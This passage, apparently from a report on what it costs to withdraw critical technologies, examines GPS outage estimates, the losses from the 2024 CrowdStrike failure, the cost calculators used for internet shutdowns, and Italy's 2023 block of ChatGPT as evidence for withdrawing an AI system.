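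These gaps inflate the national ratio as well. Without the losses that have no matching benefit, it falls from 29 to 24. One large gap lowers the ratio instead. Car insurance based on tracking a driver's behaviour has a benefit of £1.3 billion a year, but the analysts could not tell whether young drivers would become reckless in an outage, so they estimated no loss. Leaving out this benefit too brings the ratio back up to about 26. That could still be too high, since a presentation of the 2017 study published by ESA, the European Space Agency, describes the benefits as a lower bound.

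The ratio is also misleading over time. It was about 56 in 2017 and had roughly halved by the update because the benefits had doubled. The loss per day had not fallen, so the lower ratio does not show that Britain's fallbacks had become twice as good. In the emergency services, the ratio fell from about 55 to 32 even though the loss more than doubled. A system that becomes more useful will tend to have a lower ratio, although people would give up more by withdrawing it.

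### The first day and the rest of the week

A day-long outage would cost £1,424 million, about 30% more than an average day of a week-long one. The analysts attribute the difference to surprise, since drivers would not know at first that the satellites had failed and control rooms would not have had time to bring in staff.

The update assumes that a quarter of the week's loss from the emergency services falls on the first day. If that loss were the same every day, the national figure for the first day would be about £1,046 million, slightly below the daily average. The seven-day calculation does not support the quarter, because it assumes that ambulances are four minutes late all week and that control rooms cannot add any call handlers. The first day could plausibly be the worst, but the update contains little evidence for this beyond its assumptions.

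Other sectors would lose less at first. Farmers would do something else for a day, at no cost. The maritime loss would be £95 million on the first day, compared with an average of £214 million a day over the seven days, partly because the seven-day figure includes a further week of clearing queues. These differences matter for withdrawal because advance notice would remove much of the surprise on the roads, but an automated port would still need other equipment.

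### What a better series would need

The analysts also estimate that suitable backup technology could cut the seven-day loss by almost half, or nearly £3.8 billion. That is about three times what wider use added to the loss between the two studies. A government could therefore sharply reduce the cost of an outage even as satellite use kept growing.

Whether that would make the satellites easier to withdraw depends on how long the backup works. Better clocks could prevent all the losses from a seven-day outage but be useless after two months. A second source of time and position, such as eLoran, an improved version of Loran, would still work if the satellites never came back.

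Britain has begun to build such backups. According to *Positioning, navigation and timing overview* (2025), the government has set up an office to improve resilience, and in November 2024 the Royal Institute of Navigation published a checklist to help businesses prepare. RNT Foundation's *Impact of GNSS loss to UK* (2026) reports that the UK and France are starting to establish eLoran and timing networks over optical fibre. There appears to be no later British estimate to show whether any of this has reduced the loss. The foundation, which Goward heads, might not welcome one, since it praised a recent infographic on Britain's dependence for not trying to estimate the economic impact.

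A third estimate would be most useful if the analysts kept the outage at seven days and ran the 2017 data through the same model, instead of multiplying the old result by 1.4. They would also need to keep the same list of uses and prices, and report new uses separately. Otherwise, a change in how they value ambulance delays could look like a change in dependence.

The national total should also come with separate figures for use and fallback in each sector. The use figures would show the share of the work that relies on satellites, separately from the amount of work. The fallback figures would show how long the equipment lasts and how well people manage without it. London Economics could keep collecting the use figures from market data, but the fallback figures require tests. An ambulance service could run a control room for one shift without satellite tracking and record how much longer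 crews take to arrive. If it did this every few years, the analysts could replace their assumed four minutes with a measurement, and the estimate would reflect any decline in skills.

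## What did the CrowdStrike failure cost, and what does that cost measure?

Unlike the failure described in the GPS estimates, the software failure of 19 July 2024 actually happened, and some of the organisations it hit later published their losses. It began at 04:09 UTC, when the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty routine update to Falcon, its security product, which looks for signs of hacking on the computers of large organisations. Windows computers that installed the update crashed, restarted and crashed again.

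CrowdStrike reversed the update 78 minutes later, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had hit about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many stayed broken until somebody went to each one and repaired it by hand. In its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows machines running Falcon was back to about 99% of its earlier level by 29 July, ten days after the update.

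### How Parametrix reached $5.4 billion

The most quoted estimate comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the Fortune 500, the American companies with the highest revenue, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. That total includes $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in banking and $860 million at the six airlines. Manufacturing, the largest sector by revenue, lost only $36 million.

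About a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were affected. They lost an average of $44 million each, from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. That average excludes companies that had no disruption, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*. Across all 500 companies, it would be about $11 million.

Parametrix does not publish the formula, but its report *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) describes the data, which come mainly from monitoring the service status of more than 6,000 technology businesses. About 300 of them report an interruption on a normal working day, and 700 did on 19 July. The share of interruptions that the companies called critical rose from 18% to 39%.

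These data are good evidence that something unusual happened, but most of the estimated loss fell on hospitals, banks and airlines, and software companies were among the least affected. The results list the affected companies' yearly revenue beside their losses, so the model probably calculates losses as an assumed share of revenue. The airlines' estimated loss of $860 million is about 1.7 days of their revenue. Parametrix published its total on 24 July, while Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights.

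The estimate leaves out smaller American companies, all foreign companies and all indirect losses. *Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 paper on managing automated systems, mentions worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion but doesn't explain their basis.

### Checking the estimate against Delta's accounts

Delta Air Lines (2024) reported in October that the failure cost it about $380 million in revenue, mostly refunds and compensation, and $170 million in extra expenses such as hotel bills and crew costs. It saved $50 million in fuel because it cancelled 7,000 flights over five days. The net loss was $500 million, or about $71,000 per cancelled flight.

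Delta's $500 million loss is three and a half times Parametrix's average for an airline. The average is misleading because it divides the loss equally among six companies, and two of them, Southwest and Alaska, do not use CrowdStrike and cancelled relatively few flights, as Fortune (2024) reported. Parametrix's total, however, is roughly the right size. If United and American lost as much per cancelled flight as Delta, their losses over the first three days were about $120 million and $60 million. Adding Delta's loss gives roughly $680 million, which leaves $180 million of the total for the other three airlines. That looks somewhat high.

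Delta had a reason to estimate a high cost because it was preparing to sue CrowdStrike. But it reported the same number in its quarterly results, where overstating it would have been risky. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta's negligence suit to proceed, so a court may eventually examine the number. CrowdStrike argues that its contract limits what it owes Delta to less than $10 million.

Even an accurate figure for Delta's loss would not measure the loss to society. Refunds cost the airline money, but passengers get that money back. Some travellers presumably booked with other airlines, and analysts quoted by Fortune thought that rivals had gained from Delta's trouble. But the failure also disrupted the plans of 1.3 million Delta customers, whose lost time appears in Delta's accounts only to the extent that the airline compensated them.

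### Hospitals

Independent evidence exists on the disruption to healthcare, the largest item in Parametrix's estimate, but not on its cost. Tully, Rao and colleagues measured the disruption in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), using a system they had built to detect cyberattacks on hospitals. Every three hours, the system checked which of a hospital's internet addresses responded. They counted a hospital as disrupted if the number fell at least two standard deviations below its level in the previous two weeks. They also tested the interfaces through which hospitals share patient records.

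About a third of the hospitals, 759 of 2,232, showed a disruption. A few of these may have had unrelated problems, since this kind of threshold will sometimes trigger by chance. But the record-sharing interfaces failed 128 times that day, compared with an average of six a day in the previous two weeks, so most of the effect must be real.

The researchers then looked at each of 1,098 failed services and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, such as systems for viewing scans or monitoring unborn babies. More than half were either irrelevant, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

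Tully and colleagues had no data on what happened to patients. They could not rule out that staff inside a hospital still had access to a system that appeared to be down from outside. A hospital's network can also respond normally while half the computers on its wards are still broken.

Parametrix's $1.94 billion equals roughly six hours of revenue for all the healthcare companies in the Fortune 500 combined. That seems high for lost revenue alone, because most of the hospitals' networks were back in about that time and doctors keep treating patients on paper when the computers are down. Extra staff costs might explain some of it. The two studies also cover different organisations. The Fortune 500's healthcare companies include insurers and drug wholesalers, while many hospitals belong to universities or charities that are not on the list. Neither study puts a price on a delayed diagnosis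 or a missed warning from a monitor.

### What insurers expected to pay

Insurance claims could in principle provide another check, because insurers ask for proof of the loss. Based on past studies, Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of its estimated total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. *Who Governs the Machine?* repeats the 10% to 20% as if it were the actual result.

Other early forecasts varied widely. Fortune reported ranges of $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the risk modellers CyberCube. *CrowdStrike Disruption* (Cappelletti, 2024) reports that the rating agency Fitch expected $5 billion to $9 billion worldwide. Fitch's forecast could be right only if companies outside the Fortune 500 had very large losses. There appears to be no published final figure.

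A final figure for insured losses would still miss most of the damage. As Cappelletti explains, many cyber policies pay only for malicious attacks, and ordinary business interruption policies usually require physical damage. Policies that cover software failures typically exclude the first four to twelve hours of an outage, so a hospital whose systems were down for five hours might have had no claim. Insured losses would mostly come from organisations that recovered slowly.

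### Why Delta took five days

The three largest US airlines had the same fault on the same morning, so the differences in their cancellations show how much the cost depends on recovery. The cancellation figures in the table are from Travel Weekly's *Delta hasn't recovered from the CrowdStrike tech outage*.

| Airline | Flights cancelled, Friday to Sunday | Largely back to normal |
|---|---|---|
| American | 860 | Friday evening |
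| United | 1,706 | Monday |
| Delta | 4,675 | after five days |

The amount of repair work explains part of the difference. United's staff restored more than 26,000 computers and other devices one at a time, across 365 airports, according to Reason Foundation's *Airlines should learn from CrowdStrike outage*. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers. About 60% of Delta's most important programs ran on Windows, and so did their backups, so the backups failed too.

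Delta cancelled more than four times as many flights as United, and repair work alone does not explain the difference. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, attributed the biggest delay to losing the program that tracks flight crews. Delta had aircraft and crews but did not know where the crews were. American's chief executive credited his company's quick recovery to protecting this information. Other explanations are possible. A lawyer for Microsoft accused Delta of failing to modernise its systems, and one industry expert thought the experience of the staff on shift that night could have made a difference.

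If Delta had cancelled only as many flights as American, its loss at $71,000 a flight would have been about $60 million instead of $500 million. This estimate is rough because a short disruption probably costs less per flight than a long one, but most of Delta's loss clearly came from its slow recovery. In terms of the formula from the introduction, Delta's share of output lost stayed high for days after CrowdStrike reversed the update.

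The cost per minute depends on which period the analyst counts. The faulty update was available for 78 minutes, the typical hospital network was down for about five hours, and Delta needed five days to recover. Dividing $5.4 billion by 78 minutes gives $69 million a minute, and by five days gives about $750,000 a minute.

### Broken computers and missing security software

All of these losses came from computers that stopped working. A crew-tracking program does not need Falcon to run, so if Delta had removed Falcon the day before, its flights would have left as usual. The airline would have been easier to hack until it installed a replacement.

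Southwest and Alaska show that an American airline can operate without CrowdStrike. China's large airlines also operated without it, and OAG's *CrowdStrike Travel Chaos* (2024) found that they kept close to their normal schedules that weekend.

The cost of doing without Falcon is mainly the extra risk of a break-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 2% chance each year of an attack costing $50 million if it uses Falcon, and a 10% chance without any protection. A month without protection would then add about $330,000 to its expected losses. The average affected company in Parametrix's estimate lost more than a hundred times as much from the outage. With a rival product in place, the extra risk could be close to zero. The risk would be larger if every customer lost protection at the same time, because hackers would notice.

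A costly fault can be a reason to get rid of a product, since a customer who leaves CrowdStrike also avoids its next bad update. The $5.4 billion loss may therefore be a reason to switch CrowdStrike off, and it doesn't measure what switching it off would cost. Similarly, if an AI agent corrupted a company's records, the damage would be little evidence of whether the company could work without the agent.

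### What the customers did

Almost all of CrowdStrike's customers stayed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company's gross retention rate (the percentage of the previous year's subscription revenue that it kept) was over 97% in the first full quarter after the failure, down less than half a percentage point. CrowdStrike (2025) still reported 97% the following June.

The fact that customers stayed with CrowdStrike does not show that they were unable to leave. They had alternatives, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they looked most often at Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft. Many probably still thought CrowdStrike had the best product and expected the company to be more careful in future. Others may have been partway through a multi-year contract.

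CrowdStrike also offered customers about $60 million in credits, along with discounts and extra features, to persuade them to stay. The effect shows up in its net retention rate, which also counts changes in how much the remaining customers spend. According to Latka, citing the company's annual report, that rate fell from 119% to 112% in the year to January 2025. Existing customers were still spending more than a year earlier, but the increase had shrunk by more than a third.

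The setback was temporary. CrowdStrike reported that both retention rates rose in the quarter to July 2026. By November, the company was adding new subscription revenue 58% faster than a year before, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026).

Customer retention is better evidence of how hard CrowdStrike is to replace than the $5.4 billion is, because it at least reflects customers' decisions to stay or leave. But customers may stay because they like the product or because it is hard to replace. The few who left could help separate these reasons if they reported how long switching took and what it cost.

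### When removing software causes a failure

Replacing software can also cause faults, and the cost of those faults is part of the cost of withdrawal. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. About 80,000 of its 5.2 million customers left that year.

*Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) models the two costs separately for a company that goes back to an older version of a piece of software, typically for two years. One is the cost of the older version's worse performance over that time, and the other is the expected cost of an outage caused by the change itself.

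In the model, a bank's payment software most likely has a 30% chance of a severe outage. A typical outage lasts six hours and costs $2 million an hour, so the expected loss is about $3.6 million, before fines and compensation. The model's actual average would be higher, because it includes a small chance of a much longer outage. The probability is based partly on statistics on how often software changes cause outages, but the length of the outage is an assumption.

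A careful operator can reduce this part of the cost by making the change in stages and keeping the old system running until the new one works. TSB instead moved its customers over a single weekend. The lost performance is harder to avoid, and it is the part that corresponds to the benefit forgone.

### Cloud failures

A failure at a cloud provider comes closer to showing what it costs to do without a service. If Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, stops working, its customers lose the service but their own computers still work. Parametrix warns insurers not to use CrowdStrike as a guide to such failures, because hospitals were hit hard in July 2024 but depend less on AWS and its competitors than technology companies do. In some earlier failures, more than 1,000 of the businesses that Parametrix monitors reported an interruption, compared with 700 on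 the day of the CrowdStrike crash.

The published figures for cloud failures are hard to compare with Parametrix's. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about how computers save data, lists a loss of $500 million to $650 million for the AWS failure of October 2025. That is about a tenth of the CrowdStrike estimate, but the paper does not explain which companies or losses the range covers.

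The same list includes an average cost of $9,000 per minute of downtime, from the research firm Gartner. An analyst can multiply this rate by the length of a failure to estimate the loss. At that rate, a company would need to be down for more than 80 hours to lose $44 million, but large companies lose more per minute than average ones, so both figures could be right. The bigger problem is that a flat rate leaves out holdover and adaptation, so it would give American and Delta the same loss for the same 78 minutes.

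Cloud failures also end quickly, usually within a day. Most customers wait for the service to come back, because switching providers would take far longer than the failure. Their losses can show how well they cope with a pause, but not how long they would need to switch if the service never came back.

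## What do government internet shutdowns show about switching something off on purpose?

Unlike a cloud outage, an internet shutdown is deliberate. A government orders phone and internet companies to cut off a country or region, or to block a few popular apps, usually to stop protests, control the news or prevent cheating in exams. The Internet Society (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for open access, found shutdowns in 61 countries between 2019 and 2025.

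Shutdowns are closer to a withdrawal than a GPS failure or the CrowdStrike crash is, because an authority decides to stop a service the economy depends on and can choose the date and the area. Governments often plan and announce shutdowns beforehand, as the Internet Society (2025) notes in the handbook for its cost calculator, and some last for months, which gives people time to adapt. But most governments intend to restore the internet eventually. They also want some of the disruption, because they often aim to stop people communicating, whereas an operator withdrawing an unsafe AI system would want to disrupt its users as little as possible.

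### Estimating the loss from the size of the digital economy

The most widely used method comes from Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, estimated the cost of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over the year to June 2016. For a complete national shutdown, his formula is:

$$C = Y \times \frac{T}{365} \times d \times (1 + m)$$

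Here $Y$ is the country's yearly GDP, $T$ the length of the shutdown in days, $d$ the share of GDP that comes from the digital economy, and $m$ a multiplier for the effect on other businesses. West took $d$ from projections by the Boston Consulting Group, which ranged from 1.5% in Indonesia to 12.4% in the UK. He set $m$ to 1.54, based on a Harvard professor's 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. The total is therefore 2.54 times the direct loss.

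West adjusts the formula for partial shutdowns. He multiplies the result by a region's share of the population if only that region loses the internet, and by the share of people with mobile subscriptions if only mobile internet stops. For blocked apps he replaces $d$ with 0.23%, an estimate of what free services such as Google, Facebook and Wikipedia added to American GDP in 2013.

In terms of the introduction's basic formula, West sets the share lost to 1 on every day and the backlog to zero. He therefore assumes that the thirtieth day costs as much as the first and that nobody postpones a purchase until the internet returns. The multiplier is also doubtful because it describes jobs that exist over years, not output lost in a week. West nevertheless considers his total conservative because it leaves out lost tax revenue and damage to investors' confidence.

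Of West's formulas, the one for apps probably overstates the loss most. Morocco blocked internet calls on services such as Skype and WhatsApp for 182 days, and West puts the cost at $320 million. He calculated that figure as if Moroccans had lost all the free services, but they lost only the calls. National app blocks make up $1.04 billion of his $2.4 billion total.

CIPESA, an African policy organisation, adapted the method for sub-Saharan Africa in 2017. Advocacy Assembly's *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, a guide for journalists and campaigners, describes its three steps. The analyst first estimates the direct loss from the internet sector's share of GDP, much as West does. The analyst then adds indirect costs, including the savings that businesses lose when they go back to working offline, and finally adds a "disruption markup" to the return that investors would demand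 from the country.

The last step is included because, according to CIPESA's *Report Launch* (2017), losses continue long after the connection returns. This is plausible because a foreign investor who has seen one shutdown will expect another. But there is little evidence for the size of these indirect costs, and Advocacy Assembly lists the reliance on estimates as a limitation. CIPESA's total was up to $237 million for ten countries over a combined 236 days, or up to about $1 million a day.

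NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) applies both methods on a website where users choose a country, a type of shutdown and a duration. NetBlocks, which monitors internet disruptions, uses the CIPESA model for sub-Saharan Africa and the Brookings formula elsewhere. The tool's latest listed update, from November 2021, uses GDP for 2020 and raises the digital shares of the G20 countries by 10% for each year since they were published. NetBlocks describes the results as "rough estimates". Its founder, Alp Toker, told Index on Censorship that the group built the tool because "financial figures make authorities listen".

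### Looking for the loss in GDP data

The Internet Society helped develop COST but now has its own calculator, NetLoss. Its economists look in national statistics for the loss a shutdown causes, rather than assuming its size.

They first predict how long shutdowns last in each country, based on protests and other conflict, elections, and whether the country had a shutdown in the previous 12 months. They then compare GDP with the predicted length, allowing for inflation, education, urbanisation and the age of the population. This gives a coefficient, $\delta$, for how much lower GDP tends to be with each extra day of shutdown.

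The study uses predicted shutdowns because riots can both provoke a shutdown and damage the economy, which would make the shutdown look more harmful than it was. The predictions must be based on something that makes shutdowns more likely but has no other connection with GDP, and the study uses elections and earlier shutdowns. Earlier shutdowns are a questionable choice because, if CIPESA is right about lasting losses, last year's shutdown directly lowers this year's GDP.

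The calculator then uses this formula:

$$L = \delta \times 100 \times \frac{Y}{365} \times T \times k$$

$L$ is the loss, $Y$ is yearly GDP at purchasing-power parity (adjusted for price differences between countries), $T$ is the shutdown's length in days, and $k$ is the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. In the Internet Society's example, India shuts down the internet completely for ten days in 2021. With a $\delta$ of 0.0000085, a GDP of $10.19 trillion and a $k$ of 35%, the loss is $83 million, or about 0.03% of what India produces in ten days.

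Two parts of the formula are hard to justify. Because of $k$, the estimated cost of a total shutdown is lower in a year when the government also blocked many apps, although blocking the apps makes no difference to the damage. Multiplying the coefficient by 100 would normally turn it into a percentage, but the calculator then uses the result as a fraction of one day's output. Since the coefficient describes yearly GDP, it would be simpler to multiply it by yearly GDP, which gives about $87 million for each day instead of $8 million.

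The study behind the calculator has similar problems. In *Net Loss*, Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) analysed 92 countries from 2019 to 2022 and describe their results as correlations, not causal estimates. The link between shutdowns and GDP was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for COVID-19, and a second method found an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the cost of one more day of shutdown in India, $68 million in the text and $8,025 million in the appendix. The appendix multiplies GDP by 0.003, whereas the text describes a fall of 0.003 percentage points, which is a hundred times smaller. The larger figure cannot be right, because 0.3% of a year's GDP is more than a country produces in a day.

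### One day without the internet in Italy

The two calculators give very different estimates for a one-day internet shutdown in Italy. In a policy brief, the Internet Society puts the cost at close to $5 million. CloudZero, a software company that ran COST for 47 countries in May 2024, reports $643 million.

NetBlocks does not publish the steps behind each result, but the Brookings formula with NetBlocks' later adjustments reproduces it. The same method also gives figures within 1% of COST's for the United States, the UK and India. The NetLoss calculation below uses the coefficient and the value of $k$ from the Indian example, and a GDP of about $3.5 trillion for Italy.

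| Step | COST | NetLoss |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's output in a day | $5.18bn (2020, at market exchange rates) | $9.6bn (at purchasing-power parity) |
| Share lost | 3.5%, raised by 40% to 4.9% | 0.085% |
| Further adjustment | × 2.54 for effects on other businesses | × 0.35 for the type of shutdown |
| Calculated loss | $644m | $2.9m |
| Published loss | $643m | close to $5m |

The Internet Society does not list its inputs for Italy. A $k$ of about 60% would produce its figure.

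The published results differ by a factor of about 130, mostly because the methods count different shares of output as lost. COST gives a loss of 12% of the day's output for Italy. The same steps give 44% for the UK, which is hard to believe. The Boston Consulting Group calculated its digital shares from spending and investment on the internet, most of which would continue or be postponed during a one-day shutdown. For example, a company planning to buy new servers would buy them a day later.

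NetLoss compares GDP over whole years, so it rightly leaves out spending that people only postpone. But the shutdowns in the data were often regional, and the calculator does not distinguish them from national ones. If a day without internet in one city counts the same as a day without it in the whole country, the average cost per day will look low. The countries that had shutdowns were also unlike Italy. Their average GDP per person was about $7,500, against $23,300 for the other countries, and they had less than a quarter as many fixed broadband connections per person.

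Italy's phone and internet companies alone earn far more than $5 million a day, so NetLoss's figure is almost certainly too low. Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* gives a third estimate, which falls in between. It cites the consultancy Deloitte's estimate that a country with medium connectivity loses 1% of its daily GDP. For Italy that would be about $52 million, and a well-connected country would presumably lose more. A one-day shutdown would probably cost Italy between about $50 million and a few hundred million dollars, but the country has never had a national shutdown to check this against.

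An official willing to switch off the internet only if it cost less than $100 million a day would therefore go ahead with one calculator and refuse with the other. Both calculators come from organisations that oppose shutdowns.

### The yearly totals

Most news reports on the worldwide cost rely on one yearly study. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* runs each shutdown through COST and adds up the results:

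| Year | Shutdowns | Countries | Hours | Estimated cost | Russia's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 23 | 46,788 | $24.6bn | $21.6bn |
| 2023 | 196 | 25 | 58,807 | $9.1bn | $4.0bn |
| 2024 | 167 | 28 | 70,451 | $7.7bn | at most $1.6bn |
| 2025 | 212 | 28 | 120,095 | $19.7bn | $11.9bn |

Top10VPN reviews VPNs, services that disguise a user's internet traffic and can get around some blocks. In its report, it says it strongly opposes internet censorship and advises readers to install a VPN before a shutdown starts, so it has commercial and political reasons to prefer a high total. But its calculations seem to follow published rules, and the most likely source of exaggeration is COST itself.

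Top10VPN's total depends heavily on how it treats Russia. In 2025 Russian authorities slowed many Western websites by letting only the first 16 kilobytes of data through, too little to load a modern page. Top10VPN treated this as an outage of the affected platforms and put the cost at $3.7 billion, almost a fifth of the world total. It calls this figure a high-level approximation.

The large drop after 2022 is partly an artefact of the counting method. Top10VPN stops counting a social media block after 365 days because it assumes that people have moved to other platforms by then. Russia's 2022 blocks were still in place in 2025 but no longer counted. People adapt gradually, but the rule cuts the cost from its full amount to zero after day 365.

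Top10VPN counts overlapping shutdowns in different regions separately, so its total can include the same hour more than once. Sources also define shutdowns differently. Access Now's *Rising And Resisting In The Darkness* (2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, about 50% more than Top10VPN.

No estimate of the cost of Iran's 2026 internet shutdowns appears to be based on what Iranian businesses actually lost. Iran cut off the internet on 8 January during protests over inflation. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) quotes an estimate of $37.4 million a day from Simon Migliano, Top10VPN's head of research. A later blackout had lasted 25 days by 24 March, according to Digital Blackout Iran (2026). At the January rate, it would have cost about $935 million by then.

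Statista reported that COST put the cost of a week-long Iranian shutdown in November 2019 at about $61 million a day. The estimated daily cost fell by almost 40% in six years, but Iranians probably did not become less dependent on the internet. NetBlocks had updated its GDP figures and exchange rates in that time, and Iran's GDP is worth fewer dollars when its currency falls.

### Governments that accepted the cost

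Despite these errors, shutdowns provide evidence of how decision-makers behave when switching a service off is expensive, which the GPS and CrowdStrike figures cannot. Governments have often gone ahead. Top10VPN's count of shutdown hours rose more than sixfold between 2019 and 2025, from 19,207 to 120,095. Better monitoring may explain some of the increase, but governments kept ordering shutdowns even as people came to rely on the internet for more.

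Myanmar is probably the clearest case of a government continuing shutdowns despite their cost. Tagat and colleagues report a World Bank estimate that shutdowns there cost nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021, roughly 4% of the country's yearly output. Over a third of the companies the World Bank surveyed said that limited internet access had severely constrained their business. The restrictions continued, and Top10VPN estimates that they cost another $1.89 billion in 2025, when at least one shutdown lasted the whole year. The Internet Society (2017) describes a 94-day shutdown elsewhere in early 2017.

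Tagat and colleagues found that the best predictor of an internet shutdown was an earlier one by the same government. The Internet Society counted 140 shutdowns in Iraq between 2018 and 2025. A government that underestimated the cost the first time could have learned from the experience, so repeated shutdowns suggest that it either found the cost acceptable or did not notice it.

Some of these governments had little to gain. Several have shut down the internet for a few hours at a time to stop students cheating in exams, and Top10VPN estimates that exam shutdowns cost more than $140 million worldwide in 2025. The Internet Society says there is no evidence that shutdowns prevent cheating or restore public order. It opposes shutdowns, so it has a reason to say this, but no government seems to have published evidence that they work.

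A large outage cost did not stop the Saudi authorities from blocking internet services, because other people paid it. In 2016 they blocked calls and messages on WhatsApp, Skype and similar apps, and local news sources gave the phone companies' lost revenue as the main reason. West estimates that 45 days of the block cost the country $465 million. Even if the real figure was a tenth of that, the phone companies stood to gain while their customers bore the loss.

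Democracies have accepted such costs as well. Indian authorities ordered hundreds of shutdowns between 2019 and 2022, a Brazilian judge cut off about 100 million WhatsApp users for a day in 2016, and Italy's data protection regulator stopped ChatGPT for some weeks in 2023. But no rich country appears to have turned off its whole internet for a long time. Russia's shutdowns cost $11.9 billion in 2025, the largest national total that year but only about half a per cent of Russian yearly output. These cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would accept a loss of, say, 10% of GDP.

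### Evasion and partial shutdowns

Governments probably accepted smaller costs than the published estimates, because many people evade the restrictions. When Uganda restored its internet in January 2026 but kept social media blocked, demand for VPNs immediately rose to 2,237% above its usual daily average. Migliano estimated that the block had cost $8.6 million by then. Top10VPN bases such estimates on the country's number of internet users, so they do not fall when people get around the block.

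A complete blackout is much harder to evade, since a VPN needs a connection. Some people use satellite internet or apps that pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth. One of these apps, Bitchat, reached the top of Uganda's app stores with about 28,000 downloads, in a country of roughly 50 million people. Evasion therefore does little to reduce the cost of a blackout.

Evasion also limits what we can learn from past shutdowns about withdrawal. If people keep using a blocked service, the block costs the economy little partly because it has failed. A government that blocked a dangerous AI model while its citizens reached it through servers abroad would see a low economic cost but achieve little.

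Most shutdowns are also partial. West's data make this especially clear:

| Type of shutdown, July 2015 to June 2016 | Number | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| Whole internet, whole country | 36 | 19.7 |
| Whole internet, one region | 7 | 363.5 |
| Mobile internet, whole country or one region | 23 | 67.0 |
| Particular apps | 15 | 302.8 |

The 36 complete national shutdowns lasted an average of only 13 hours. Governments kept restrictions in place for months mainly when the restrictions affected one region or a few apps. The Iranian blackouts of 2026 are an important exception, showing that a government will sometimes do without the whole internet for weeks. This still seems rare, and Iran did it during a crisis that may have threatened the government's survival.

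The preference for partial shutdowns suggests that cost matters to governments, even if it seldom stops them from ordering shutdowns. In 2025, Jordan limited its exam restrictions to messaging apps near the exam centres, for no more than 90 minutes at a time. Algeria, which used to block the internet during exams, appears to have stopped. Nobody has shown that cost estimates persuaded either government, and public anger may have mattered more. Top10VPN suggests that Russia may also be slowing websites to avoid the political damage of an open ban.

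An authority withdrawing an AI system could similarly start with the uses that are easiest to replace. That works if the danger comes from particular uses, such as giving an AI agent control of payments. It works less well if the system itself is unsafe, since every remaining copy would still be a risk.

Governments can also exempt themselves from a shutdown. Top10VPN explains that internet companies can make the addresses of chosen users or regions unreachable while government institutions stay online. A ministry that relied on an unsafe AI system for its own work could not exempt itself from the system's withdrawal without leaving the danger in place, so it would need a fallback like everyone else.

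## What has happened when AI services stopped or were banned?

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, because it saw no legal basis for the company's mass collection of personal data. It lifted the block four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns. China, Russia and North Korea had already banned ChatGPT, but Italians had used it freely for four months before losing it overnight. People in neighbouring countries kept access, so economists could compare the two groups. This made Italy the first national test of how people's work changes when an AI service stops.

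### Programmers in Italy

Programmers are easy to study because GitHub, a website where they store and share code, keeps a public record of what each user does and when. Within three weeks of Italy's block of ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Their main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block with those after it.

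Among users who listed an employer or another organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by 1.0 point in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the 1.2-point difference to the block. The average chance was 2.4%, so by this measure these developers' output fell by about half. The difference was no longer significant over the next three working days. They suspected Italians had lost the time looking for ways around the block, because Google searches for VPNs and the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, had both risen.

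The estimated 50% fall in releases is very uncertain because releases are so rare. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to one of about 91%. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and users without an organisation showed no significant effect on any of the four measures. Only one of the eight comparisons was therefore significant, and if the eight were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

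The version that replaced this draft, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), has a different result. It added Spain, raised the sample to more than 36,000 users, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Its main measure became whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and this showed no significant change overall. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes.

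Experienced users were about as active as before but closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other things to fix). Across all users, the chance of closing an issue on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, roughly a third of the 1.4% average. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar pattern when they pretended that the block had come a week earlier or in the week before Easter 2022.

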